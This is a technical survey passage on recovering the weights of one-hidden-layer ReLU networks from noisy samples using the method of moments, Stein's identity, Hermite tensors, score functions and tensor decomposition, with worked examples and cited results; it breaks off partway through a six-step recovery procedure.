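# Recovering the weights of a two-layer neural network from noisy samples with moment methods

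## The model, the noise and what counts as recovery

A neural network turns an input into an output by alternately multiplying by matrices, whose entries are called weights, and applying a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Weight recovery is the task of working out an unknown network's weights using only a list of inputs and the network's outputs for them, where each output has some random error added.

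Some algorithms provably recover the weights of a network with one hidden layer. Given enough samples and certain conditions on the weights and inputs, the weights they compute lie within a chosen distance of the true ones. Many of these algorithms use the method of moments. They average products of the outputs and functions of the inputs, arrange the averages in a matrix or higher-dimensional array, and compute the weights from them, mostly by linear algebra.

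Training a one-hidden-layer network to fit arbitrary data is NP-complete, as Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*. Nobody therefore expects a fast algorithm that works on every dataset, and recovery theorems need some conditions. They usually assume that the data came from a network of the same kind as the one being sought. This is a strong assumption, since the labels on a collection of photographs, for example, don't come from a ten-neuron network. The theorems are therefore more useful for understanding when the problem can be solved at all than for training networks in practice.

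### The network and its noise

The input x is a vector of d numbers. The network has k hidden neurons, and neuron i has a weight vector w_i, also of length d. It computes the inner product w_i·x and applies an activation function φ. Most of what follows concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, φ(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a random term ξ, the label noise:

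y = a_1 φ(w_1·x) + … + a_k φ(w_k·x) + ξ

As an example with d = k = 2, let w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (1, 1), with output weights 2 and 5. For x = (3, 1), the hidden values are 3 and 4, and the output is 26 plus noise. For x = (3, −4), the second neuron has inner product −1, so it contributes nothing and the output is 6 plus noise.

If the network has several outputs, y, ξ and each a_i become vectors. With the w_i as the rows of a matrix W and the a_i as the columns of a matrix A, the model is y = Aφ(Wx) + ξ, where φ acts on each entry separately. Some papers call this model a two-layer network because it has two weight matrices, others call it a one-hidden-layer network, and a few count the layers of nodes and call it a three-layer network. The model has no bias terms, which are constants added before the activation.

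The noise has mean zero and variance s², and it is independent of x unless stated otherwise. Independence is a restrictive assumption, since in many measurements the error grows with the size of the signal. Some of the results below hold without this assumption.

### Rank, singular values and tensors

Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a linear combination of the others, and the rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows. Rank is too coarse for noisy data because two vectors one degree apart are independent, but almost any measurement error will make them hard to distinguish.

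Singular values measure how close the rows of a matrix are to being linearly dependent. A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes. For a k × d matrix with k ≤ d, the smallest singular value, s_min, is zero exactly when the rows are dependent. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. If W has two unit rows at an angle θ, its singular values are √(1 + cos θ) and √(1 − cos θ). At 90 degrees both are 1. At 10 degrees they are 1.41 and 0.12, with condition number 11, and at one degree the condition number is about 115. Recovery algorithms divide by small singular values, so these numbers determine how much an error in the averages grows when the algorithm computes the weights.

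A tensor is an array with three or more indices. Three vectors u, v and z give the tensor u⊗v⊗z, whose entry at position (i, j, l) is u_i v_j z_l. Such a tensor has rank one, and the rank of a general tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025), a review, emphasises that a tensor usually splits into rank-one pieces in only one way, apart from the order of the pieces and rescalings within each piece, whereas a matrix splits in infinitely many. For instance, the 2 × 2 identity matrix equals uuᵀ + vvᵀ for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors u and v, so the matrix does not determine the pair. In the simplest case, a tensor's split is unique if the first vectors of the pieces are linearly independent, the second vectors are too, and no two of the third vectors are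 proportional. If each piece comes from one neuron, this uniqueness lets an algorithm recover the neurons.

### What the data can determine at best

Even unlimited noiseless data do not determine the weights completely. Swapping two neurons, along with their output weights, leaves the function unchanged, so with ten neurons there are 3,628,800 equally correct answers from reordering alone. When φ is the ReLU, φ(ct) = cφ(t) for every c > 0, so one can also multiply w_i by c and divide a_i by c without changing the function. To fix the scale, the usual convention is to give every w_i length one and let a_i carry the scale. With a single output, Zhong and colleagues instead put the scale into w_i, so that a_i is +1 or −1.

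Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call reordering and positive rescaling the trivial symmetries. A set of weights is identifiable if every other set that computes the same function differs from it only by these symmetries. They prove that every ReLU architecture, including deep ones, has an open set of identifiable weights if its input and hidden layers have width at least two. For a two-layer network, the goal of parameter recovery is to find the weights up to order and positive scale.

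Some ReLU networks have one more ambiguity. The ReLU is the sum of a linear part and an absolute-value part, φ(t) = ½t + ½|t|, so replacing w_i by −w_i changes only the sign of neuron i's linear part. If the vectors a_i w_i of several neurons sum to zero, negating all of those neurons' weight vectors leaves the function unchanged because the linear changes cancel. For example, suppose three neurons have weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all with output weight 1. At x = (1, 2) the hidden values are 3, 0 and 0, and negating all three weight vectors changes them to 0, 1 and 2. Both networks output 3 at this point, and they agree at every other input too. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this example with biases included and proves that no further kind of ambiguity exists once the obvious redundancies (neurons with zero weight, neurons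 that point in the same direction) are removed.

He also shows that only reordering and rescaling remain if no output weight is zero, no two neurons have proportional weights, and no way of adding and subtracting some of the vectors a_i w_i gives zero. Weights chosen at random from a continuous distribution satisfy these conditions with probability one, but the conditions don't ensure recovery from noisy samples. If the third weight in the example changes from (0, −1) to (0, −0.999), the conditions hold, but the network and its negated twin differ by only 0.001 times the second coordinate of x. Their weights are far apart, yet modest noise hides the difference. A lower bound on s_min(W) protects a recovery algorithm because it keeps every such sum away from zero. Most of the parameter guarantees in the moment literature assume linearly independent weights in some form, which also forces k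 ≤ d.

Noise affects how many samples one needs, but not what is identifiable. Since ξ has mean zero at every x, the average label at x is the network's true value there, so infinitely many samples would determine the function.

The inputs can also make the individual weights impossible to recover. If w_1·x and w_2·x have the same sign for every input x that occurs, the two neurons together act like a single neuron with weight a_1w_1 + a_2w_2, and no amount of such data will separate them.

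### Right weights or right predictions

Parameter recovery means producing estimates ŵ_i and â_i that are close to the true parameters after matching the estimated neurons to the true ones. A prediction guarantee is weaker and only requires a function f̂ whose average squared distance from the true function f is small. f̂ need not be a network with k neurons, or a network at all, and learning theorists call this improper learning.

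If the recovered weights are accurate, the network's predictions are too. The ReLU satisfies |φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ |s − t|, so an error of size δ in one weight vector changes the output by at most |a_i| δ ‖x‖.

A network can predict well without recovering the parameters. Take two neurons at an angle of 10 degrees, with unit weights and Gaussian inputs, and replace both by a single neuron with weight w_1 + w_2. The two functions differ only on the thin wedge of inputs where w_1·x and w_2·x have opposite signs, and both inner products are small there. For a small angle θ in radians, the mean squared difference is about θ³/(6π). At 10 degrees this is about 0.0003, or one seven-thousandth of the mean square of the output. The merged neuron therefore predicts very well, but it does not recover the parameters, because the network now has one neuron instead of two. With noise variance 1, any method would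 need thousands of samples to detect the difference.

Two recent results make the gap between prediction and parameter recovery clearer. In *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that learns any sum of k ReLUs with positive output weights under Gaussian inputs, using samples and time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, with no condition on the angles between the weights. The algorithm outputs a linear function plus at most k absolute-value terms, and one of those terms may replace several true neurons. In *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, Zheng (2026) gets the same kind of prediction guarantee with a positive ReLU network of at most k + min(k, d) neurons. Neither result guarantees recovery of the weights, so neither contradicts the need for well-separated weights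 in parameter recovery.

The merged neuron is enough for forecasting, but parameter recovery is necessary when the hidden weights are themselves of interest, as when each neuron represents a physical source or mechanism.

### Two settings

Algorithms with provable guarantees need either some knowledge about the inputs or a lot of information in each label. The results in later sections fall into two settings, which differ in how much they rely on these two sources of information.

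In the Gaussian-input setting, the network has one output and x follows the standard normal distribution in d dimensions. Zhong and colleagues study this setting without noise. If the inputs are normal with mean zero and a different covariance, one can estimate the covariance and transform them to the standard case, with some loss of accuracy. The inputs need not be Gaussian if their density is known. For twice-differentiable activations, Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, use the score function, a normalised derivative of that density. In general, one cannot estimate a score function efficiently from samples, so it has to be known from another source.

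Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs*, introduced an algorithm for the symmetric-input setting, which assumes almost nothing about the inputs except that x and −x are equally likely. The network must have at least k outputs, so that each sample gives at least k different mixtures of the same k hidden values. A symmetric distribution can still have any amount of structure; it may be a mixture of many clusters, as long as each cluster has its mirror image. They suggest making arbitrary data symmetric by adding the negative of every input, which at most doubles the labelling effort. For images, the negative is the picture with inverted colours. This works only if someone can label the new inputs, which rules out most existing datasets that can't be queried again.

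The requirement for many outputs is the harder one to meet in practice. The symmetric-input setting excludes networks that predict one number per input, no matter how large the sample is.

### Why not minimise the squared error

For a network with k neurons, the weights that minimize the average of (ŷ − y)² approach the true weights as the amount of data grows, but they are hard to reach by gradient descent from a random start.

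Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, trained a network on easy synthetic data, with Gaussian inputs, no noise, perpendicular weight vectors and fresh samples at every step. The test error levelled off above zero under various learning-rate schedules. Their experiments suggested that training was stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error although a much better solution exists elsewhere.

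In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) then proved that such minima exist for every k from 6 to 20, with Gaussian inputs, perpendicular unit weights and all output weights equal to one. The proof is computer-assisted. They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point with error well above zero, checked in exact arithmetic that the gradient there was tiny and that the error curved upwards in every direction, and used a Taylor expansion to show that a true local minimum lies very close by. They found none for k below 6. In 1,000 runs for each k, the share that got stuck tended to rise with k.

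Fitting a network with one more neuron than the true one made bad minima much rarer, though they proved that some remain for several sizes. With two or more extra neurons, none of their runs up to size 20 got stuck. Adding neurons is an easy fix for prediction but an awkward one for recovering the weights, because the fitted network then has neurons with no counterpart in the true one, and with noisy data nothing identifies them as surplus. Ge, Lee and Ma design a different objective and prove that it has no bad minima. The method of moments either avoids the search or uses it only to refine an estimate that is already close.

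### One neuron by the method of moments

A moment is an average of a product of random quantities. In the method of moments, one estimates a moment from data, derives how it depends on the unknown parameters, and solves for those parameters.

Without an activation, the model is y = w·x + ξ, which is ordinary linear regression. Multiplying both sides by x and averaging over inputs and noise gives E[yx] = E[xxᵀ]w, because (w·x)x = xxᵀw and the noise term averages to zero. Both E[yx] and E[xxᵀ] are easy to estimate, and inverting E[xxᵀ] then gives w.

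Now put the ReLU back, so that y = φ(w·x) + ξ. It looks as if the calculation should break, since φ(w·x) is not linear in w. For symmetric inputs it survives with one change, a factor of one half:

E[yx] = ½ E[xxᵀ] w

To prove it, start with the part without noise, E[φ(w·x) x]. Since x and −x are equally likely, replacing x by −x throughout leaves the average unchanged:

E[φ(w·x) x] = E[φ(−w·x)(−x)]

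Both sides are the same number, so each equals the mean of the two:

E[φ(w·x) x] = ½ E[(φ(w·x) − φ(−w·x)) x]

For any number t, φ(t) − φ(−t) = t, because φ(t) = t and φ(−t) = 0 when t ≥ 0, while φ(t) = 0 and φ(−t) = −t when t < 0. The bracket therefore equals w·x, and the right side is ½E[(w·x)x] = ½E[xxᵀ]w.

The noise contributes the remaining term in the moment, E[ξx]. If ξ is independent of x, this term equals E[ξ]E[x], which is zero because E[ξ] = 0. The weaker condition E[ξ | x] = 0 is enough, since averaging over ξ at each fixed x already gives zero. The noise can therefore be larger for larger inputs, as long as its mean is zero at each x.

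The observation is due to Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018), in *Learning One Convolutional Layer with Overlapping Patches*, who stated it for leaky ReLUs as well. These multiply negative numbers by a slope α between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them by zero, and the factor ½ becomes (1 + α)/2. They assumed only the weaker noise condition. Their own algorithm, Convotron, is iterative: it corrects a guess for w one sample at a time. Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues turned the identity into a direct formula, which takes three lines:

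1. v = (1/n) Σ_j y_j x_j
2. C = (1/n) Σ_j x_j x_jᵀ
3. ŵ = 2C⁻¹v

This method fits a straight line through the origin to the data, ignoring the ReLU, and doubles the slope. Beyond symmetry, it requires only that C be invertible, so the inputs must vary in every direction. The error falls like 1/√n, and a later section gives its size.

A small example shows where the factor 2 comes from. Suppose x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, w = 2, and there is no noise. The labels are 0, 0, 2 and 6, so E[yx] = (2 + 18)/4 = 5. Since E[x²] is also 5, the formula returns 2 · 5/5 = 2, the correct weight. If x were only 1 or 3, with equal probability, the neuron would be on for every input. E[yx] would be 10, E[x²] would still be 5, and the formula would return 4. The factor 2 makes up for the inputs on which the neuron is off, which are half of all inputs when the distribution of x is symmetric but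 need not be otherwise.

The same pairing argument covers higher moments. Write x^{⊗q} for the tensor product of q copies of x. Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for symmetric inputs, whenever p + q is even,

E[φ(w·x)^p x^{⊗q}] = ½ E[(w·x)^p x^{⊗q}]

When p + q is even, (w·x)^p x^{⊗q} takes the same value at x and −x. The neuron is on at exactly one of these two points (unless w·x = 0, where it makes no difference), so averaging φ(w·x)^p x^{⊗q} over the pair gives half that value. Setting p = q = 1 recovers the single-neuron identity, and p = 2, q = 0 gives E[φ(w·x)²] = ½ wᵀE[xxᵀ]w. The rule fails when p + q is odd. For example, the average of φ(w·x) is positive, while the average of w·x is zero.

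With k neurons and one output, the identity applies to each neuron in turn and the results add up:

E[yx] = ½ E[xxᵀ] (a_1w_1 + … + a_kw_k)

The first moment gives only the weighted sum of the neurons' weight vectors, which does not determine the individual vectors. For the three neurons (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) with equal output weights, this sum is zero. With several outputs, the first moment is E[yxᵀ] = ½ AW E[xxᵀ], which gives the product AW. This product does not determine A and W, because AB⁻¹ and BW have the same product for any invertible matrix B. Separating the neurons therefore requires higher-order moments.

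## Choosing a moment that contains the weights

The first moment, E[yx], merges all the neurons into one vector, so the obvious next attempt is to average y times the matrix xxᵀ. Suppose x is standard normal and the network is a single ReLU neuron with unit weight w and output weight 1. Write z for w·x, which is then a standard normal number. In the direction of w the average is E[φ(z)z²] = 2/√(2π), and in every perpendicular direction it is E[φ(z)] = 1/√(2π). Altogether,

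E[φ(w·x) xxᵀ] = (1/√(2π)) (I + wwᵀ)

The term wwᵀ contains the weight. The identity matrix I appears whatever the weight is, and averaging y(xxᵀ − I) instead removes it. Higher-order moments contain more terms of this kind, and the Hermite tensors are the polynomials in x that remove all of them.

### Stein's identity

Let z be standard normal and let g be a smooth function that does not grow too fast. Then

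E[z g(z)] = E[g′(z)]

This identity, due to the statistician Charles Stein, follows from one integration by parts. The standard normal density p satisfies p′(z) = −z p(z), so ∫ z g(z) p(z) dz = −∫ g(z) p′(z) dz = ∫ g′(z) p(z) dz, where the last step is the integration by parts. With d inputs, applying the same argument to each coordinate gives E[f(x)x] = E[∇f(x)], where ∇f is the vector of partial derivatives of f.

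The left side is an average of labels times inputs, which we can compute from data. The right side is an average derivative, which we can't observe directly but which contains the weights, because the gradient of φ(w·x) is φ′(w·x)w.

Using the identity twice gives second derivatives. Write δ_ij for the number that is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Then

E[f(x) x_i x_j] = E[∂_i(f(x) x_j)] = E[x_j ∂_i f(x)] + δ_ij E[f(x)] = E[∂_i ∂_j f(x)] + δ_ij E[f(x)]

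Moving the last term to the left gives E[f(x)(x_i x_j − δ_ij)] = E[∂_i ∂_j f(x)], which explains the matrix xxᵀ − I in the single-neuron example. Each further use of the identity adds one derivative. The general rule is E[f(x) He_m(x)] = E[∇^m f(x)], where He_m is the Hermite tensor of order m and He_{m+1}(x) = x ⊗ He_m(x) − ∇He_m(x). The entries of the first four are:

- He_1: x_i
- He_2: x_i x_j − δ_ij
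- He_3: x_i x_j x_l − x_i δ_jl − x_j δ_il − x_l δ_ij
- He_4: x_i x_j x_l x_r − (x_i x_j δ_lr + x_i x_l δ_jr + x_i x_r δ_jl + x_j x_l δ_ir + x_j x_r δ_il + x_l x_r δ_ij) + δ_ij δ_lr + δ_il δ_jr + δ_ir δ_jl

With a single input, these become t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and t⁴ − 6t² + 3. Code that literally follows the notation in Zhong and colleagues' formula for the fourth-order tensor will double-count each of the three products of δ's in the last group of terms.

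### The moments of a network

Each derivative of φ(w·x) with respect to x brings out one more factor of w, so the m-th derivative is φ^(m)(w·x) w^{⊗m}. If w_i has length one, w_i·x is standard normal, and the average of φ^(m)(w_i·x) is the same number c_m for every neuron. For a network with one output and standard normal inputs, this gives

E[y He_m(x)] = c_m (a_1 w_1^{⊗m} + … + a_k w_k^{⊗m}), with c_m = E[φ^(m)(z)] = E[φ(z) He_m(z)]

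The noise contributes E[ξ He_m(x)], which is zero whenever E[ξ | x] = 0. The average of y He_m(x) over the samples estimates E[y He_m(x)].

The second formula for c_m contains no derivatives, which is convenient for the ReLU because of its kink at zero. Over the positive half-line, the normal distribution has E[z] = 1/√(2π), E[z²] = 1/2, E[z³] = 2/√(2π), E[z⁴] = 3/2 and E[z⁵] = 8/√(2π), where each average counts negative z as zero. Therefore

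- c_1 = E[φ(z)z] = 1/2
- c_2 = (2 − 1)/√(2π) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399
- c_3 = 3/2 − 3 · 1/2 = 0
- c_4 = (8 − 12 + 3)/√(2π) = −1/√(2π) ≈ −0.399

The coefficient at order three is zero because the ReLU is the sum of a linear part, which contributes only to order one, and an absolute-value part, which is even and so contributes only to even orders. Zheng gives a closed formula for the even-order coefficients, and the next is c_6 = 3/√(2π).

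A ReLU neuron's third-order coefficient is zero only when the neuron has no bias. For a neuron φ(w·x + b), the coefficient is −b times the standard normal density at b, which is −0.24 at b = 1, so third-order moments can handle a ReLU network with sizeable biases.

Other activations lose other orders:

| Activation | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 | c_4 | Lowest order that separates the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
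| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0 | −0.399 | 4 |
| Squared ReLU, max(t, 0)² | 0.798 | 1 | 0.798 | 0 | 3 |
| tanh | not zero | 0 | not zero | 0 | 3 |
| Quadratic, t² | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | none |

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^{−t}) is a constant plus an odd function, so for m ≥ 1 its c_m is zero for the same m as with tanh. For both functions, c_m also depends on the length of w_i, because that length cannot be moved into the output weight as it can with the ReLU.

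With a quadratic activation, choosing a different moment doesn't help, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. The network computes xᵀ(a_1 w_1 w_1ᵀ + … + a_k w_k w_kᵀ)x, which depends on the weights only through the matrix in parentheses. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights 1 compute x_1² + x_2². Every rotated copy of that pair computes the same function, so no method can tell them apart with any amount of data.

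The lowest order that works is preferable because sampling noise grows quickly with the order. A Hermite tensor of order m has d^m entries, and the mean of its squared norm is d(d + 1)…(d + m − 1). For d = 50, the typical norm of a single He_m(x) is about 50 at order two, 364 at order three and 2,650 at order four. The signal's norm is O(1), so the noise has to be averaged out over many samples.

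For the ReLU one has to pay for order four. Zhong and colleagues then reduce the tensor to order three by multiplying it along one index by a random vector α, which leaves

c_4 (a_1 (α·w_1) w_1^{⊗3} + … + a_k (α·w_k) w_k^{⊗3})

The numbers α·w_i are treated as constants because none of them is exactly zero, but some may be small. If α has standard normal entries and there are ten perpendicular weights, the smallest |α·w_i| is typically about 1/8, so sampling error can easily hide that neuron's term. Repeating the step with several vectors α reduces this risk.

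Even-order moments also do not determine the sign of each weight, since (−w)^{⊗4} = w^{⊗4}. This ambiguity produces the negated networks of the previous section. The first moment resolves it when the weights are linearly independent, because changing any of the signs then changes the sum a_1 w_1 + … + a_k w_k.

### Why a matrix is not enough

The second-order moment of a ReLU network does not determine the weights, although it contains every w_i and is far easier to estimate than the fourth-order moment. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and output weights 1 and 1 give, up to the factor c_2, the matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Weights (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5 with output weights 1.6 and 0.4 give the same matrix. This second pair are the matrix's eigenvectors, so an eigenvector computation would return them even if the first pair were the true weights.

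The fourth-order moment distinguishes these networks. Contracting it with (0, 1) in all four places gives 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for the first network and 0.32 for the second, again up to the constant.

If the weight vectors are perpendicular, they are eigenvectors of the matrix, and an eigendecomposition finds them as long as the output weights all differ. If two output weights are equal, rotating the corresponding pair of weight vectors within their plane doesn't change the matrix, so the eigendecomposition can't identify them.

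Adding the first moment to the second helps only small networks. A network with k neurons and unit weights has kd free parameters. The second moment, a symmetric d × d matrix of rank k, has kd − k(k − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, and the first moment, which lies in the span of the weights, adds k more. With four or more neurons, the total is less than kd. For d = 50 and k = 10, there are only 465 numbers to determine 500 unknowns, so a continuous family of networks shares both moments.

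The uniqueness rule for tensors from the previous section applies to moments of order three and above. If the weights are linearly independent and no coefficient is zero, the moment splits into k rank-one pieces in only one way, and each piece belongs to one neuron. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* gives this uniqueness as one reason for using tensors. The other is that a d × d matrix has rank at most d, so it cannot separate more neurons than there are inputs, whereas a tensor sometimes can.

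The matrix does determine the span of the weights, meaning the set of all their linear combinations. Zhong and colleagues compute the span first and use it to shrink the tensor from d to k entries per side, so they need fewer samples. For some problems, the span is enough. In *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) look for the inputs that affect the label when the network may have many layers. Whatever the later layers are, the second-order moment has the form WᵀHW, where W holds the first-layer weights and H is an average of second derivatives. An input that affects the label has a non-zero column in W, and also in any other matrix whose rows form a basis of the same span. For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, they prove that H is invertible if the weights are linearly independent and no output weight is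 zero, so the matrix determines the whole span.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Hermite tensors give wrong answers when the inputs are not normal. Suppose half the inputs come from a normal distribution centred at (1, 1) and half from one centred at (−1, −1), both with identity covariance. Then E[xxᵀ − I] is the matrix of ones. If the label is always 1, the second-order moment equals this matrix, which looks like a neuron in the direction (1, 1) even though the label does not depend on x.

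The remedy is to repeat the integration by parts with the true density p of the inputs. For the first derivative this gives E[f(x) S_1(x)] = E[∇f(x)] with S_1(x) = −∇p(x)/p(x), which is the same as −∇log p(x). The general score function in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* is

S_m(x) = (−1)^m ∇^m p(x) / p(x)

and it satisfies E[y S_m(x)] = E[∇^m f(x)], in particular E[y S_3(x)] = E[∇³f(x)]. For standard normal inputs, S_m is the Hermite tensor He_m. Applied to a two-layer network, the third-order identity gives

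E[y S_3(x)] = λ_1 w_1^{⊗3} + … + λ_k w_k^{⊗3}, with λ_i = a_i E[φ‴(w_i·x)]

If the neurons have biases, they go inside φ‴ and the form stays the same.

The identity needs a density that is smooth and falls to zero at the edge of its range. The normal distribution meets both conditions. The Laplace density ½e^{−|t|} works at order one, where the score is the sign of t. At order two, p″/p = 1 everywhere except at zero, where the kink adds a term, so the correct identity is E[f(x)] − f(0) = E[f″(x)], not E[f(x)] = E[f″(x)]. Inputs that take only the values 0 and 1 have no density to differentiate, and *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* points out that learning with them includes learning parity with noise, a problem widely believed to be hard.

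Unlike with Gaussian inputs, the distribution of w_i·x depends on the direction of w_i, so each neuron has its own coefficient. For a ReLU neuron, if q_i is the density of w_i·x, the coefficients of orders two, three and four are q_i(0), −q_i′(0) and q_i″(0). For inputs centred at μ or −μ with equal probability, q_i″(0) is (w_i·μ)² − 1 times the normal density at w_i·μ. A neuron with w_i·μ = 1 therefore drops out of the fourth-order moment, and one cannot check for this beforehand because the weights are unknown.

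### Where the density comes from

The score depends only on the inputs, so it can be obtained without labels. Sometimes the density is known because the experimenter chose it, as in a survey or a drug trial with a designed sample. The density need only be known up to a constant factor, which cancels in ∇^m p / p.

A second easy case is a density of known form with a few unknown parameters. For normal inputs with mean zero and unknown covariance Σ, the first score is Σ⁻¹x, and one replaces Σ with its estimate. Tian, Wu and Feng (2025), in *Nonlinear Multiple Response Regression and Learning of Latent Spaces*, prove that this replacement adds an error of order k√(d/n) to a first-order estimate of a k-dimensional span. Du and colleagues find that at second order the required sample size grows like d² whether Σ is known or estimated. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning CNN Filters via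 Generalized Stein's Method*, analyse the same replacement for convolutional filters, each of which is one weight vector applied to many patches of an image. For a mixture of normal distributions with identity covariance, the score at x is an average of Hermite tensors centred at the component means, weighted by the probability that x came from each component.

The Gaussian formula may work tolerably well on data that are only roughly normal. Tian and colleagues used it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, where their second-order method did slightly worse than the first-order one. They suggest the false normality assumption and the small sample as possible reasons.

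Without a known form, one has to estimate derivatives of an unknown density in d dimensions. Gao, Makkuva and colleagues (2018), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions*, do this with a local fit. Around each point x they fit a polynomial of degree r to the logarithm of the density, using the samples nearby. Its coefficients estimate the derivatives of log p, and S_m is a polynomial in those derivatives. For example, S_2 = ggᵀ + G, where g is the gradient of log p and G its matrix of second derivatives. For r at least m, they bound the error of the estimated score at a point by a constant times

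d^{m/2} n^{−(r + 1 − m)/(2r + 2 + d)}

The bound shrinks slowly with the number of samples when the input dimension d is large, because d is in the denominator of the exponent. For the fourth-order score with r = 4, the exponent is −1/(10 + d), so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many samples for d = 2, about a million times as many for d = 10, and about 10¹⁸ times as many for d = 50. With a known score, halving the error of a moment takes four times as many. A higher degree r improves the exponent if the density is smooth enough, but a polynomial of degree 10 in 50 variables has about 75 billion coefficients.

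These are bounds on the error at single points, and errors at different points may partly cancel in the average over the data. But in general, using another estimator doesn't remove the dependence on dimension. *Learning the score under shape constraints* (2025) cites n^{−2/(d+4)} as the best possible rate for the squared error of the first-order score alone, for densities with light tails and a score that does not change too abruptly. At that rate, halving the squared error in 50 dimensions takes 134 million times as many samples. Higher-order scores are even harder to estimate. According to *Optimal score function estimation via derivatives constraints* (2026), the best rate for the ν-th derivative of a density with s derivatives is n^{−2(s−ν)/(2s+d)}. With s = 5, the exponent for the fourth derivative is a quarter of the exponent for the first.

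Gao and colleagues tested their estimator only in two dimensions. The errors shrank roughly like n^{−1/2} for Gaussian inputs and like n^{−0.13} for the fourth-order score of a mixture. They also trained a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons on the mixture centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A loss built from estimated scores recovered the weights, while the loss that Ge, Lee and Ma had designed for Gaussian inputs got stuck. This recovery is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the true weights were the coordinate axes, so w_i·μ = 1 for both neurons, which makes the exact fourth-order moment zero. The estimator in this experiment also fits only a quadratic to log p, which is too coarse for a fourth-order score by their theorem. The success must therefore come from the approximation and not from the identity they set out to test.

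### Recent work on estimated scores

Most estimators in this family still assume the density is known. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026), which studies how to choose actions when the reward depends on one unknown direction, states that the learner must know the density. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (2026) calls that assumption unrealistic and estimates the first-order score from data, using either a kernel method or a neural network. It favours the kernel method for small samples and warns that the network is unstable without a lot of data.

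Stein's identity makes it possible to fit a score without knowing the true score. For any vector-valued candidate function s(x), E[s(x)·S_1(x)] equals the average of ∂_1 s_1 + … + ∂_d s_d. The mean squared distance between s and S_1 is therefore E[‖s(x)‖²] minus twice that average, plus a constant that does not depend on s. Minimising this over s requires only the inputs, and the technique is known as score matching. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* suggests obtaining S_1 this way and computing higher scores from the recursion S_m = −S_{m−1} ⊗ ∇log p − ∇S_{m−1}. However, the recursion differentiates an estimated function, and a small error in a function can produce a large error in its derivative.

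*Distributional Shrinkage II* (2025) avoids this by fitting the ratio of the m-th derivative to the density directly. For densities of one variable, the error of this fit falls as n^{−1/2} for every m, provided the ratio is smooth enough, and larger m requires more smoothness. The one-variable case is enough when the inputs are independent, because p is then a product and every entry of S_m is a product of one-variable ratios. For example, the entry of S_4 at position (1, 1, 2, 3) is the second-order ratio of x_1 times the first-order scores of x_2 and x_3. *Low-Rank Single-Index Bandits with Unknown Links* (2026) extends its first-order method to unknown smooth densities of this product form, at a slower rate than with a known density.

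Another approach applies when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. *Simultaneous Approximation of the Score Function and Its Derivatives* (2025) proves that a neural network can then approximate the score and all its derivatives up to a given order, with a size that depends on the dimension of the surface and not on d. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but does not establish how many samples are needed to find it.

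The methods here that plug estimated scores into a regression all use first- or second-order moments, so they recover a span or a single direction, not the separate weights of several neurons. Even at those orders, Tian and colleagues and Du and colleagues leave open the problem of estimating scores for general distributions.

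## Extracting the weights from one output

Take a ReLU network with one output, no biases, unit-length weights and standard normal inputs. Write M_m for the average of y He_m(x). By the formulas of the previous section,

- M_1 = ½ (a_1 w_1 + … + a_k w_k)
- M_2 = c_2 (a_1 w_1w_1ᵀ + … + a_k w_kw_kᵀ), with c_2 = 1/√(2π)
- M_4 = c_4 (a_1 w_1^{⊗4} + … + a_k w_k^{⊗4}), with c_4 = −1/√(2π)

If the weights are linearly independent and no output weight is zero, these three moments are enough to recover the network. The procedure has six steps:

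1. Estimate M_2 from samples.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of M_2 whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and make them the columns of a d × k matrix V. (Negative output weights produce negative eigenvalues, hence the absolute value.)
3. Replace every input x by the k numbers Vᵀx and estimate the fourth moment of those.
4. Split this small tensor into k rank-one pieces, which gives k vectors of length k.
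5. Multiply each vector by V to get a weight vector in the original d dimensions.
6. Find the output weights from M_2 and the signs of the weight vectors from M_1.

Zhong and colleagues use this order, and the other one-output methods below change one or two of the steps.

### From d inputs to k

Every w_i lies in the span of the columns of V, so w_i = VVᵀw_i and therefore w_i·x = (Vᵀw_i)·(Vᵀx). With z = Vᵀx and u_i = Vᵀw_i, the model becomes

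y = a_1 φ(u_1·z) + … + a_k φ(u_k·z) + ξ

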